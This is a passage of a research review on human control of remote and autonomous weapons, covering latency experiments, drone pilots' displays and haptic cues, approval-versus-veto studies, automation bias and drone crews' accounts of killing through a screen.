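Zingale and Taylor (2015), in *Effect of Control Latency on Unmanned Aircraft Systems During Critical Phases*, tested take-offs and landings for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Eleven drone pilots flew a simulated aircraft with little automation at delays of 180, 494, 750 and 1,026 milliseconds, half the time in a crosswind. Delays above 494 milliseconds worsened the flying and the pilots' ratings of the aircraft's handling compared with the baseline. In another landing simulation, pilots with an extra 240 milliseconds of delay flew less well but still landed the aircraft,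 while an extra second was unsafe on every measure.

The limit was lower in a test with a ground robot. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove the robot under six levels of delay, and both speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The paper calls this range the threshold, but its statistics imply only ten participants, and a larger group might have revealed smaller losses at shorter delays. The threshold may also differ for an aircraft, whose speed and stability differ from a ground robot's.

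*Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control* (Singh, 2025) suggests that even shorter delays might strain pilots in FPV-style flying. Nine pilots flew a racing simulator with delays of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds while a consumer headset recorded their brain activity. Longer delays went with more signs of strain, especially among novices. But the paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect, because its text reports a 20 to 25% rise in novices' stress at 100 milliseconds, while the highest figure in its table is 18%. The headset readings also measure strain, not flying performance, so they don't establish a limit for safe control.

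In a much larger study, Thirtyacre had 29 experienced fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights in virtual reality, each lasting about two minutes. Each pilot flew twice at each of six levels of delay, including no delay, once from a high-speed start and once from a low-speed start. The score ran from 1, when the pilot was directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, to −1, when the positions were reversed. In the fights with a high-speed start, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by 0.406. Thirtyacre reckoned that a drop of that size would turn an even fight into a probable defeat.

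The pilots often rolled too far or not far enough. With longer delays, they sometimes ended up banked in the opposite direction from the one they wanted, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also had trouble controlling their speed. They could still get behind the opponent at the longest delay, but their simulated aircraft could turn harder than the opponent's.

In the low-speed fights, every increase in delay worsened pilots' scores. In the high-speed fights, scores hardly differed among delays of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 second, possibly because pilots could hold a steady turn and had fewer corrections to make. This result is useful for comparing drones. A Reaper circling a parked truck needs few quick corrections, and its autopilot can make many of them. An FPV drone diving at a moving truck needs constant quick corrections, so a delay that the Reaper crew barely notices could make the FPV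 pilot miss.

### Where FPV pilots look

The most detailed evidence on how people fly drones using a forward camera comes from racing. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, tracked the eyes of 21 experienced pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots flew two ten-gate courses, one level and one with climbs and descents, and tried to complete as many laps as possible in two minutes.

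On average, a pilot first looked at a gate 1.5 seconds and 16 metres before reaching it. Before a turn or a climb, pilots looked towards the inside of the path they were about to fly. Their steering commands followed their gaze by about 220 milliseconds.

At this speed of roughly 11 metres a second, the drone travels about 2.3 metres between the pilot's eye movement and the matching command. Another 300 milliseconds of link delay would add 3.2 metres, and the gate openings were only 2 metres wide. Racing pilots can manage some delay because they look ahead and the gates don't move, whereas a truck might brake or somebody might step out from behind it.

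The 220 milliseconds is the time between a pilot's glance at a familiar gate and a turn the pilot already intended to make. Calling off an attack will normally take longer. If a child is beside the truck, the pilot has to notice the child, understand what this means, give up the plan and steer elsewhere. By then the drone may be too close to avoid the truck.

Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza's pilots watched an ordinary monitor that filled about 47 degrees of their view, so the experiment cannot show what goggles add. FPV goggles usually show the view from a fixed camera, so turning one's head does not change the picture. In some designs, the pilot's head movements steer the aircraft. Zhao, Allison and Vinnikov (2018), in *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter*, pointed out that such designs add a delay because the drone has to turn before the picture can change. They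 built a virtual-reality test to measure how this delay affects flying and simulator sickness, the nausea that can arise when the motion a person sees does not match the motion the inner ear senses. A headset can avoid part of the problem if the drone sends a wider picture than the pilot needs and the headset immediately shows the part the pilot turns towards, but the wider picture uses more radio bandwidth.

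### Touch in place of motion

A pilot on board feels a gust of wind through the seat, but a Predator pilot saw it only as a jolt in the video, and might miss the jolt or attribute it to something else. This matters most when the pilot is landing the aircraft by hand.

Draper and Ruff tried to restore the missing warning through the control stick. When turbulence struck, motors jerked the stick in the matching direction, with a force that depended on the gust's strength. Each participant flew 16 simulated landing trials, half of them with this feedback. The feedback made participants more aware of the turbulence, although it helped less when a mild gust struck close to the runway, where they were already alert.

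Yet participants rated the landings as harder with the feedback on. They had to counter the movement of the stick as well as the gust, and they thought the jerks were far too strong for real use. Draper and Ruff also noted a flaw in their design. The feedback gave participants a second warning in addition to the video, so a beep might have worked just as well.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology used force on the stick for a different purpose, to keep a small remote-controlled helicopter away from obstacles. Their software surrounds the aircraft with an artificial force field. Each obstacle inside the field produces a push away from itself that grows with the danger. The software combines these pushes into one force on the stick, so a pilot flying towards a wall feels the stick push back.

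Lam, Delannoy and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Haptic Feedback*, found that this force increased the minimum distance from obstacles and reduced the time that pilots spent dangerously close to them. The force was especially useful when the video did not show enough. They also looked for two problems known from robots that steer themselves by such fields: obstacles on both sides of a narrow gap can push the pilot away even when the gap is wide enough to fly through, and the stick may swing back and forth.

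A later Delft analysis, *Haptic support for avoiding static and dynamic obstacles in UAV tele-operation*, concluded that the earlier method, a field designed for walls, would not be effective enough against moving obstacles, and developed one that takes their velocity into account.

Although the force on the stick reduced collisions, pilots found it intrusive and did not always understand why the software applied it. Vibration on the body warns the pilot without moving the controls. *AeroHaptix* (2024) describes a wearable system that uses vibration to signal nearby obstacles. In tests it reduced collisions in complex surroundings, and operators reported less physical workload and a greater sense of control.

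Designers therefore have to choose between informing pilots and partly steering for them. A push on the stick indicates both the danger and the remedy, so the pilot can respond quickly. But a pilot who follows the push is letting the software steer, perhaps without noticing. This is usually harmless when avoiding an obstacle, but the same technique could nudge an FPV pilot towards a vehicle that recognition software had marked. The pilot might then feel in full control of the attack even though the software had helped to aim it.

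### Watching a map

An FPV pilot sees one scene through the drone's camera. Someone supervising ten drones usually works from a map with an icon for each aircraft, a few video windows and a list of alerts. The map can show at a glance that two drones are heading for the same road, which no single camera could. But it leaves out nearly everything a person would use to judge a target. A red truck symbol looks the same whether it is based on a clear image from 200 metres or a blurred one from 2 kilometres, and whether that image is current or four minutes old.

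Alerts can draw the supervisor's attention back to one aircraft. Donmez, Cummings and Graham compared separate warning sounds with a continuous sound that varied as a drone strayed from its course. Participants reacted 1.9 seconds (19%) sooner with the continuous sound, which implies reaction times of about 10 seconds with the separate warnings and 8 with the continuous sound. Even 8 seconds is longer than the seven left to the operator in the earlier example of a ten-second veto window. The comparison is rough, because a drone drifts off course gradually while a proposed attack can appear on the screen suddenly.

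However, the continuous sound interfered with separate alerts that a drone would reach its target late, and when people supervised several drones, it also impaired their response to late arrivals. A control room may have dozens of alerts, and a designer who tests them one at a time would miss this interference.

Operators can also receive cues through touch. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people looked for targets across several screens with touch cues, sound cues, both or neither. The group with both did substantially better than the group with neither. In another simulated drone control station, vibration on the wrist did not differ significantly from sound as a backup for visual alerts, so it might be useful in a noisy room.

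All these cues work only if a machine has first detected the event. If recognition software fails to detect an ambulance, the supervisor will feel no vibration on the wrist, and one who has come to rely on the vibration may be less likely to look for ambulances.

### Showing reasons and confidence

A supervisor who cannot check everything would like to know why the software chose a target and the level of confidence it assigned to that choice. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, discusses dashboards that show part of the software's process or its conclusions. She considers them important because operators may trust a system too much or too little if they cannot understand it. But she warns that the extra information makes the interface more complex, which can weaken human control. If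 the software continues to learn after delivery, operators may also have trained on a version that behaved differently.

In *Increasing Acceptance of Haptic Feedback in UAV Teleoperations by Visualizing Force Fields* (2017), Ho, Borst and colleagues at Delft drew the force field on the pilot's screen to show pilots why the stick was pushing back. Pilots accepted the haptic feedback more readily, but their safety, performance and workload did not change.

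This is a good outcome if the software is reliable and pilots were resisting it needlessly. It is less reassuring for a weapon, because an explanation that makes people more willing to accept the software's choices, but no better at spotting its mistakes, could lead to more wrong attacks. For example, a dashboard might highlight the cargo bed and high cab that led the software to classify a vehicle as military. An operator could find this convincing, even though many farm lorries have both features.

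Confidence figures can also mislead operators. Suppose recognition software correctly marks 90% of military trucks and wrongly marks 10% of other vehicles. Its makers test it on 500 military trucks and 500 civilian vehicles. It marks 450 of the trucks and 50 of the civilian vehicles, so 90% of its marks are correct in this test, and the makers display "90%" beside each target box.

The drone then watches a road where only 50 of 1,000 vehicles are military. The software marks 45 of these and 95 of the 950 civilian vehicles, so only 45 of the 140 marks, or about 32%, are right. The software recognises trucks as well as before, but a larger share of the traffic is civilian and the screen still shows 90%. An operator who relies on that figure will trust most of the wrong marks, while one who knows the road may do better by ignoring it.

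The experiments described here mostly measured whether a display helped people fly better, find things sooner or feel less strained. They seldom tested the separate question of whether participants could tell a fighter from a civilian. Such a test would have to count both the fighters missed and the civilians mistaken for fighters. In a hypothetical test, operators watch 50 military and 50 civilian vehicles. With plain video, they take 8 seconds per vehicle and approve attacks on 40 of the military vehicles and 5 of the civilian ones. With target boxes, they take 4 seconds per vehicle and approve attacks on 48 of the military vehicles and 15 of the civilian ones. If only speed and detection were reported, the boxes would appear to be the better display, even though they tripled the number of attacks approved on civilian vehicles.

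## Experiments on approving, stopping and following a machine's choices

The example with 100 proposed attacks assumed that operators catch the same share of errors whether a drone waits for approval (management by consent) or goes ahead unless stopped (management by exception). Researchers have compared the two in simulators since at least 2002. In other experiments, participants have no drones to supervise, and researchers measure how often a machine's advice changes a person's mind about a target.

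### Approval and veto with up to four aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft searching for targets. The participants worked under manual control, management by consent and management by exception, and a decision aid made suggestions. The aid was always right for one group and right 95% of the time for the other, and nobody told the participants which aid they had.

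In their 2007 review, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues found that management by consent gave better performance than manual control or management by exception. It also seemed to give the most trust and the best ratings of situation awareness, meaning how well people knew what was going on. Which arrangement had the lowest workload depended on the number of aircraft and the reliability of the aid.

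Management by consent may have done better because the operator has to return to each decision when it matters. Under management by exception, an operator who is looking elsewhere may never return to it. But the aid was wrong in only 5% of its suggestions to one group, and the other group saw no mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how efficiently people ran the mission than of how many errors they would catch.

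Results for the veto were more favourable in a simulation experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Cummings and Mitchell later took their estimates of waiting time from this simulation. Nine of the 12 participants were serving US Air Force officers or members of an officer training corps. After at least an hour and a half of training, each participant supervised four armed drones in two half-hour missions. Both missions had 19 targets, but the plan changed seven times in one and 13 times in the other.

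Each participant used one of four versions of the software:

| Version | What the software did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | The operator |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods and suggested postponing strikes | The operator |
| Super active | Drew the timeline and counted down to each action | The software, unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

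The veto version had the highest scores, but in the busier mission its lead was statistically significant only over the active version, not over the plain table. The active version did worst, although its software was meant to relieve the operator. Its users kept trying to rearrange the schedule around busy periods the software had highlighted, while neglecting drones that needed immediate attention.

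Mistaken attacks are the more important measure. During each mission, messages from intelligence officers cancelled some targets, and a sound alerted participants to each message. Letting a drone fire on a cancelled target counted as a critical error. Participants made one such error in the quieter mission and seven in the busier one. According to the report's opening summary, the targets attacked by mistake were friendly, and more of these errors occurred with the veto version. However, the results chapter reports no significant difference between the versions, and the manual version also had a relatively high number of errors.

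Eight errors are too few to show whether the error rate differed between versions, and the MIT experiment could easily have missed a large increase in mistaken attacks. The two missions together gave each participant about five chances to fire on a cancelled target, or about 15 chances for the three people who used each version. If the true error rates were 20% with one version and 35% with another, an experiment would need about 138 chances with each version to have an 80% probability of detecting the difference, even if every chance were independent of the others.

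Mitchell and colleagues tested levels one, two, four and six of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They omitted level five (approval) because they considered it similar to level six (veto), so their experiment also lacked the comparison that matters most for the loop terms. They treated the active version as the closest to consent, but its software proposed only changes to the schedule, never an attack. Its poor scores are therefore a weak reason to avoid asking for approval, though they are a good reason to avoid distracting suggestions. Cummings and colleagues warn in their review that performance under consent can fall sharply as the workload rises, but they cite related work from the same laboratory, so the same caution may apply.

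The participants also had to answer questions from a simulated commander, and their response times measured their spare mental capacity. Overall, people with the veto had no more spare capacity than people who armed and fired every weapon themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people with the veto had to work harder to keep track of actions they were not carrying out.

The timeline caused a different problem. In the passive and active versions, it made one part of the job so easy to see that many participants watched it almost exclusively and rarely looked at the map. Some flew drones straight through air defences. Others tried to fire because the timeline showed that a strike was due, and then found the drone circling the wrong target.

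### When approval becomes a habit

Approval failed in another way in an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues (2006), which Cummings and colleagues describe in their review. Operators supervised four, six or eight armed drones that proposed plans, including which targets to attack. They could accept a plan, reject it or substitute their own. Because the proposals were usually right, operators began accepting them automatically. With more automation, the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets.

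This resembles the operator in the earlier calculation who approves proposals without looking. The researchers had designed the system around consent, yet the problem still arose, so requiring a button press does not prevent it. They limited their final design to four drones.

People do not always stop checking, though. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise an experiment in which participants planned routes for one or three simulated drones with different amounts of automated help. They took longer when the automation was high because they spent time verifying routes from an imperfect aid. They did the checking that Bainbridge thought so difficult, but it used up the time that the automation should have saved. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that the interface has to make the software's reasons quick to grasp.

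In later experiments in the series, participants assigned new photography tasks to the drones and then changed the drones' routes to fit. They finished both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. A follow-up with a heavier workload gave further evidence of "mode errors", in which people act on a false belief about what the software is currently doing for them.

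Many designs for armed drones would mix levels in this way. A drone might change its own route unless stopped, but wait for approval before it attacks. An operator who confuses the two rules could wait for a request while the drone flies over a village, or could expect an attack to go ahead without approval when it will not. The experiments involved routes and photographs, so they can't show how often this would happen with weapons. They do suggest that giving a person control over the most serious decision can still make that person less certain who controls what.

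### Supervising more machines

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can run vary widely, largely because the person does a different job in each experiment. Cummings and colleagues collected several of them:

| What one person supervised | Estimated limit | What the person still did |
|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | 2, with reliable automation | Navigation and camera work, with the software's help |
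| Drones attacking air defences | 5 | Schedules, changes of plan and strikes |
| Munitions that search an area for targets | 8 | General goals only |
| Cruise missiles in flight | 12 | Redirecting missiles to new targets |

The estimate for search munitions assumed that they could detect targets and decide among themselves which one should attack, but they could not yet do this in practice. The limits in the table rise as the person hands over more of the work.

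The missile figure comes from Cummings and Guerlain (2007), who had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. In the simulated job, which Cummings had described earlier, the controller watches a map of every missile and target and redirects missiles when the situation on the ground changes. Controllers with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three performance measures and lost track of more of what was happening. The result is more persuasive than most because serving military personnel did a realistic task. But they assigned missiles to targets on a map, and did not have to work out from video whether a target was a military truck.

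The largest figure comes from a field study. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker studied one "swarm commander" during exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, at military training sites for urban combat. The commander's estimated workload often rose above the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. The commander could instruct groups of robots and did not have to steer each one.

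A commander can complete a mission without checking what every robot does. If each of 100 robots made only one important decision every ten minutes, the commander would face one every six seconds on average. Nobody could examine them all, so the commander would have to exercise most control through instructions given beforehand. The study also followed only one trained commander, and other people might cope less well.

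Designers have since given part of the planning to language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 flying, wheeled, tracked and legged robots that put out fires and rescued injured people at a chemical plant. A language model proposed the steps for each job, formal rules fixed which steps had to come first, and other software assigned the steps to robots. One operator confirmed or corrected the plans.

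In an 11-minute mission, the robots handled 41 jobs, and the operator made 140 inputs, or one every 4.7 seconds. That is hardly occasional supervision, even though the system was designed to limit interruptions. But the operator's work made a large difference. Chen and colleagues ran the system with and without human verification:

| | With human verification | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 15.2 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
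| Plan quality score | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Jobs finished, on average | 97.6 | 57.4 |

Checking added almost 13 seconds to planning, but the robots finished 70% more jobs. Approval improved both quality and output here because a bad plan wasted far more time than the check. The same might hold for a drone searching for a parked truck, but it would not hold for a gun that has only a few seconds to stop a missile, because a better plan would arrive too late.

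The value of the check also depended on who did it. In a separate trial with 18 volunteers, the three with relevant professional experience intervened more often than the others and ended up with better plans (9.8 against 9.0). Three people are too few to measure the effect of expertise reliably, but the direction is plausible because somebody who knows how to fight a chemical fire would find more to correct. Chen and colleagues overstate one benefit in their abstract, where they report a 49% reduction in physiological stress. In their results, participants' own ratings of workload fell by 49%, and stress fell by 11.2%. When they tried the system on real robots in a miniature plant, three operators shared eight machines.

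Fleets also change size during a mission as drones crash, run out of power or join from elsewhere. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect workload, using 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of four to 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental effort from one to seven.

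Changing the number of drones by two or four from one clip to the next had little consistent effect on accuracy, but it did affect how hard the task felt. After a reduction, people tended to report more effort than when they had watched the same number of drones twice in a row, as though some of the earlier strain remained. After an increase, they tended to report the same effort or less. When the number changed by eight, these differences in effort faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after reductions.

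This suggests that giving a control-room operator eight extra drones at once may cause more missed events than adding them gradually. The evidence is limited because the task tested only whether people noticed a missing dot. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of that monitoring, while a real operator would spend more time assigning work and dealing with unfamiliar problems.

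### How advice changes a judgement

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not report. An operator makes an error of commission by attacking a farm lorry because the software labelled it a military truck, and an error of omission by overlooking an ambulance because the software gave no alert. People show the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, when they reject a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

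*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and urban areas of China and Russia). Participants tried to identify a target in an imagined military scenario, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

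Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, or relying on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the adviser was described as highly competent or less competent.

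If the same curve applies to armed forces, a short introductory course could make matters worse by moving recruits from suspicion to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time and did not train anyone. People who know a lot about AI may also differ in education or in how carefully they answer surveys, so the curve does not show how learning more would change one soldier.

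In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were similar in age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at adjusting their trust to the advice.

Kahn and colleagues had considered reasons to expect the reverse, including the pressure on officers to decide quickly and their limited technical knowledge of AI. They suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and on decisions with serious consequences may explain the better result, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People who choose a military academy may already differ from their peers. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited by the course director completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes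 and earned them a tiny amount of course credit. The result is encouraging about future officers who have time to think, but it provides little evidence of how a tired crew would decide in the middle of an attack.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants briefly saw images, decided whether each showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. A physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen, but participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

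The random advice makes this experiment especially informative, because changing an answer to match the software's is sensible when the software is reliable. Suppose an operator identifies 70% of vehicles correctly and the software 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether a vehicle is military, the software is right about 79% of the time, so the operator should usually give way. If the software is only guessing, it is right in just 30% of disagreements, and an operator who often gave way would make more mistakes.

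Out of 100 vehicles, the operator initially gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Random advice contradicts half of each group, or 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If the operator accepts the advice in 60% of these disagreements, 21 right answers become wrong and 9 wrong answers become right. The operator's score falls from 70 to 58, even though a person is in the loop for every decision.

Holbrook's participants had little chance to discover how poor the advice was, but a crew that used such a robot for a month would probably notice. The more realistic danger is software that is right nearly all the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore catch a smaller share of a better machine's mistakes, even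 though it makes fewer of them.

### Slowing people down and training them

Designers have tried several ways to make people check a machine's advice. One is to ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. Participants in the target identification experiments already had to do this, yet Holbrook's participants still abandoned most of the answers that the robot contradicted. If the system records the operator's first answer, though, a commander can see that the software disagreed with it and ask for another look before the attack.

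*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this approach with other ways of stopping people from accepting advice too quickly, in a task about choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which could be a serious obstacle in a control room where crews can often find ways around steps they dislike.

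Such steps take time that a supervisor may not have. In the earlier ten-second example, the operator had only one second left after judging a target, which would hardly be enough to compare that judgement with the software's.

A delay may be more useful when it gives the operator something to look at. In another experiment that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, participants switched from one drone's camera to another's. An ordinary display changed the picture at once, while an automatic transition pulled back from the first scene for half a second, showed the wider area for two seconds and then took five seconds to descend to the second camera's view. The transition helped people decide where to move the camera next, despite the delay of seven and a half seconds. The results favoured a version that let the operator control the wide view. Participants were only finding places, but an operator deciding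 whether to attack a truck also has better grounds for the decision after seeing the houses around it.

Showing the software's confidence takes much less time. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 flight instructors, who used an aid for dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice than those who did not. The benefit depends on the confidence information being right for the situation, and in the earlier example of the road with few military trucks it was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn's finding about descriptions of competence is another reason for care, because a manufacturer's praise could change how operators respond without making the software more accurate.

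Operators can also learn from the machine's failures before they depend on it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who met rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. The training takes time, as does the extra checking during each later decision. It is also hard to prepare operators for failures the designers have not discovered. For example, training with blurred pictures will teach an operator to doubt them, but may not help the operator spot a decoy in a sharp picture.

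None of these experiments tested the remedies on crews approving or vetoing real attacks, and a simulator cannot reproduce the knowledge that somebody will die. That knowledge might make operators check more carefully, or fear for friendly troops might make them approve faster. The missions at MIT also lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could stay vigilant when little happens, while a drone crew may watch a road for many hours.

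Rare errors are especially hard to study in a short session. If software proposes the wrong target once in every 200 attacks, an operator who sees 20 proposals has less than a 10% chance of seeing a mistake. To show each participant five mistakes, an experimenter would need about 1,000 proposals, which would take more than four hours at 15 seconds each. Making the software err more often would save much of that time, but participants who see an error every few minutes have good reason to stay suspicious, unlike a crew that has seen 199 correct proposals in a row.

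## What drone crews report about killing through a screen

Unlike participants in a simulator, drone crews have killed people, and some have described what it was like. Their accounts are relevant to an old worry that operators of remote weapons who feel detached from killing may take less care to avoid wrongful deaths.

### How a screen might make killing easier

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argued that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. Part of the effect comes from physical distance. Cummings cited Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. She reported that 35% refused when the other person was in a remote place and 70% when that person was in sight. However, the 70%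 figure comes from a version in which participants had to hold the person's hand on a metal plate. When the person was only in the same room, 60% refused. A distant operator can see the victim through a camera but cannot touch them.

The buffer also depends on how people think about software. Airline pilots ask "What is it doing?" about their cockpit automation, as if it had a will of its own. Cummings cites interviews with 29 computer science students suggesting that even people who understand computers hold them partly responsible for errors. An operator who accepts a computer's strike recommendation might likewise feel that the computer made the decision. Small design choices could add to the detachment, and Cummings objected to a military planning tool that presented its help feature as a cheerful cartoon dog.

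Cummings distinguished this buffer from *moral disengagement*, an idea of the psychologist Albert Bandura. Moral disengagement happens in a person's mind, whereas a moral buffer is a tool or procedure that makes it easier. In Bandura's theory, people usually avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can escape this self-condemnation by using euphemisms, comparing their conduct with something worse, shifting responsibility to others, spreading it across a group or seeing the victim as less than human. In 2017 he applied the theory to drone crews and pointed to American slang such as "jackpots" for strikes. A Reaper attack offers many opportunities for moral disengagement, because a pilot can tell himself that the analysts identified the target and a commander approved the strike.

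Critics who call drone operators "cubicle warriors" argue that operators who sit safely at a console resembling a video game, and see people as marks on a screen, gradually stop thinking of them as human. They expect the problem to grow as operators move from controlling machines to monitoring them, because people who only monitor have less sense of causing the result. Designers could also make the picture more abstract on purpose to spare operators distress. Some critics conclude that nobody could then fairly hold the operator responsible, a claim that is part of the wider debate about responsibility gaps.

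This argument can hold even if operators are distressed by killing. A pilot may be upset for weeks after a strike and still have checked the target less carefully beforehand than a soldier on the spot would have. The argument is weaker when the display shows more of the target. Cummings was thinking mainly of missile controllers, who may see a target only as a point on a map, whereas a Reaper crew sees much more.

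### Watching someone for weeks

In *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) replied to Bandura. He had done eight months of fieldwork with British Reaper crews during operations against Islamic State, watched missile strikes live and interviewed 72 people. He accepted that Bandura had identified real mechanisms, but argued that the harm he saw among British crews came from moral engagement. The crews were instructed to cause no civilian deaths, and they regularly refused shots that might have killed bystanders. Sometimes this meant leaving friendly soldiers under fire while the crews kept watching.

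Lee also defended some of the comparisons that Bandura's theory treats as suspect. One sensor operator called Islamic State the easiest enemy they would ever fight, because its members executed gay men and enslaved Yazidi women and girls. This part of the reply is less convincing, because a comparison can be accurate and still make an operator less inclined to ask whether the man on the screen belongs to Islamic State.

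Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews: 45 with serving crew members, 21 with former ones and 24 with spouses and partners. Lee argues that for most of the history of air power, aircrew moved further from their targets both physically and psychologically. A fighter pilot in the First World War might fire from 100 yards, while bomber crews in the Second World War flew at up to 25,000 feet and saw a burning city but no individuals. Reaper crews are physically further away than either, but at full zoom their view is comparable to the fighter pilot's, and they can watch a target for weeks.

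One Reaper pilot told Lee that the crew would learn when a man ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children. After the strike they stayed overhead and watched his wife and children receive the body. Fast-jet crews usually lack the fuel to stay that long. Lee also sat behind a sensor operator who guided a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the missile's half-minute flight, then said his heart was beating out of his chest.

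Others reacted differently. Two interviewees could no longer kill a person, even when the target was a confirmed enemy and the strike was lawful and authorised. One very experienced crew member described being "absolutely cold", with a pulse that barely changed. Most fell in between. Lee suspects that people's capacity for empathy explains some of the difference. Former fast jet crews generally coped well, perhaps because years of training had prepared them to kill, but some people without that background coped just as well.

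*Not so remote drone warfare* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) reports similar accounts from French crews. Jeangène Vilmer distinguishes physical distance from perceptual distance, which is how far away a target seems, and epistemic distance, which is how little the operator knows about the target. A Reaper crew can be physically far from a target but perceptually and epistemically close to it. He also doubts that physical closeness restrains people as reliably as the moral-buffer argument suggests, since the killers in the Rwandan genocide mostly used machetes.

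One former fighter pilot told Jeangène Vilmer that he felt more responsible flying a drone than he had flying a jet. Jet pilots often receive targets chosen by others, while a French drone crew searches for the suspect, decides that he is an enemy, strikes and counts the dead. The pilot's sense of responsibility may have as much to do with how France organises its crews as with the video they watch. France puts the pilot, sensor operator, tactical coordinator and image interpreter in one cockpit, while a US team may work in three different places. An American pilot could see the same video and feel less responsible because he made fewer of the decisions.

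The French interviews also contain some evidence that screens can distance crews from killing. The unit's commander said that if one of the four was "a little too much in videogame mode", another would remind him that women and children were there. An image operator said that crews zoom out to protect themselves when a scene becomes too difficult. Zooming out is a moral buffer that crews can choose to use. It does little harm after a strike, but before one it could remove the detail they need to recognise a child.

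Jeangène Vilmer had talked with French crews since 2013, but his interview quotations come from four serving members of one unit, all recorded on the same day in July 2020. France had begun drone strikes only about seven months earlier, so the interviewees could describe years of surveillance but had much less experience of firing.

### Empathy and accuracy

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, tries to explain how a screen can both separate drone crews from the people they watch and connect them. He starts from the idea that the screen hides the opponent's face and body, which removes a barrier to killing. But crews spend most of their time on surveillance, and people who watch a stranger for days make up a story about his life. Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging". He concedes that it does not generally stop operators from killing, and that his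 evidence comes from press interviews.

*Drone Personnel*, an essay that draws on media theory, offers the hypothesis that even a crude image need not block empathy, because people now follow friends and relatives as symbols on a phone and drone operators may bring this habit to work. But phone users usually already know the person a symbol stands for, while a drone operator may never learn more about a person than a symbol on a military map shows.

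Even strong empathy does not make a crew's judgement accurate. Heather Linebaugh, a former US drone analyst quoted in *Drone Personnel*, recalled constant doubt about whether a blurred object was a shovel or a weapon. She and her colleagues wondered whether they had killed the right people. Her doubt shows concern for the people on the ground, but that concern could not make the image clearer. An operator can feel close to a man after watching him for weeks and still be wrong about why he visits a certain house.

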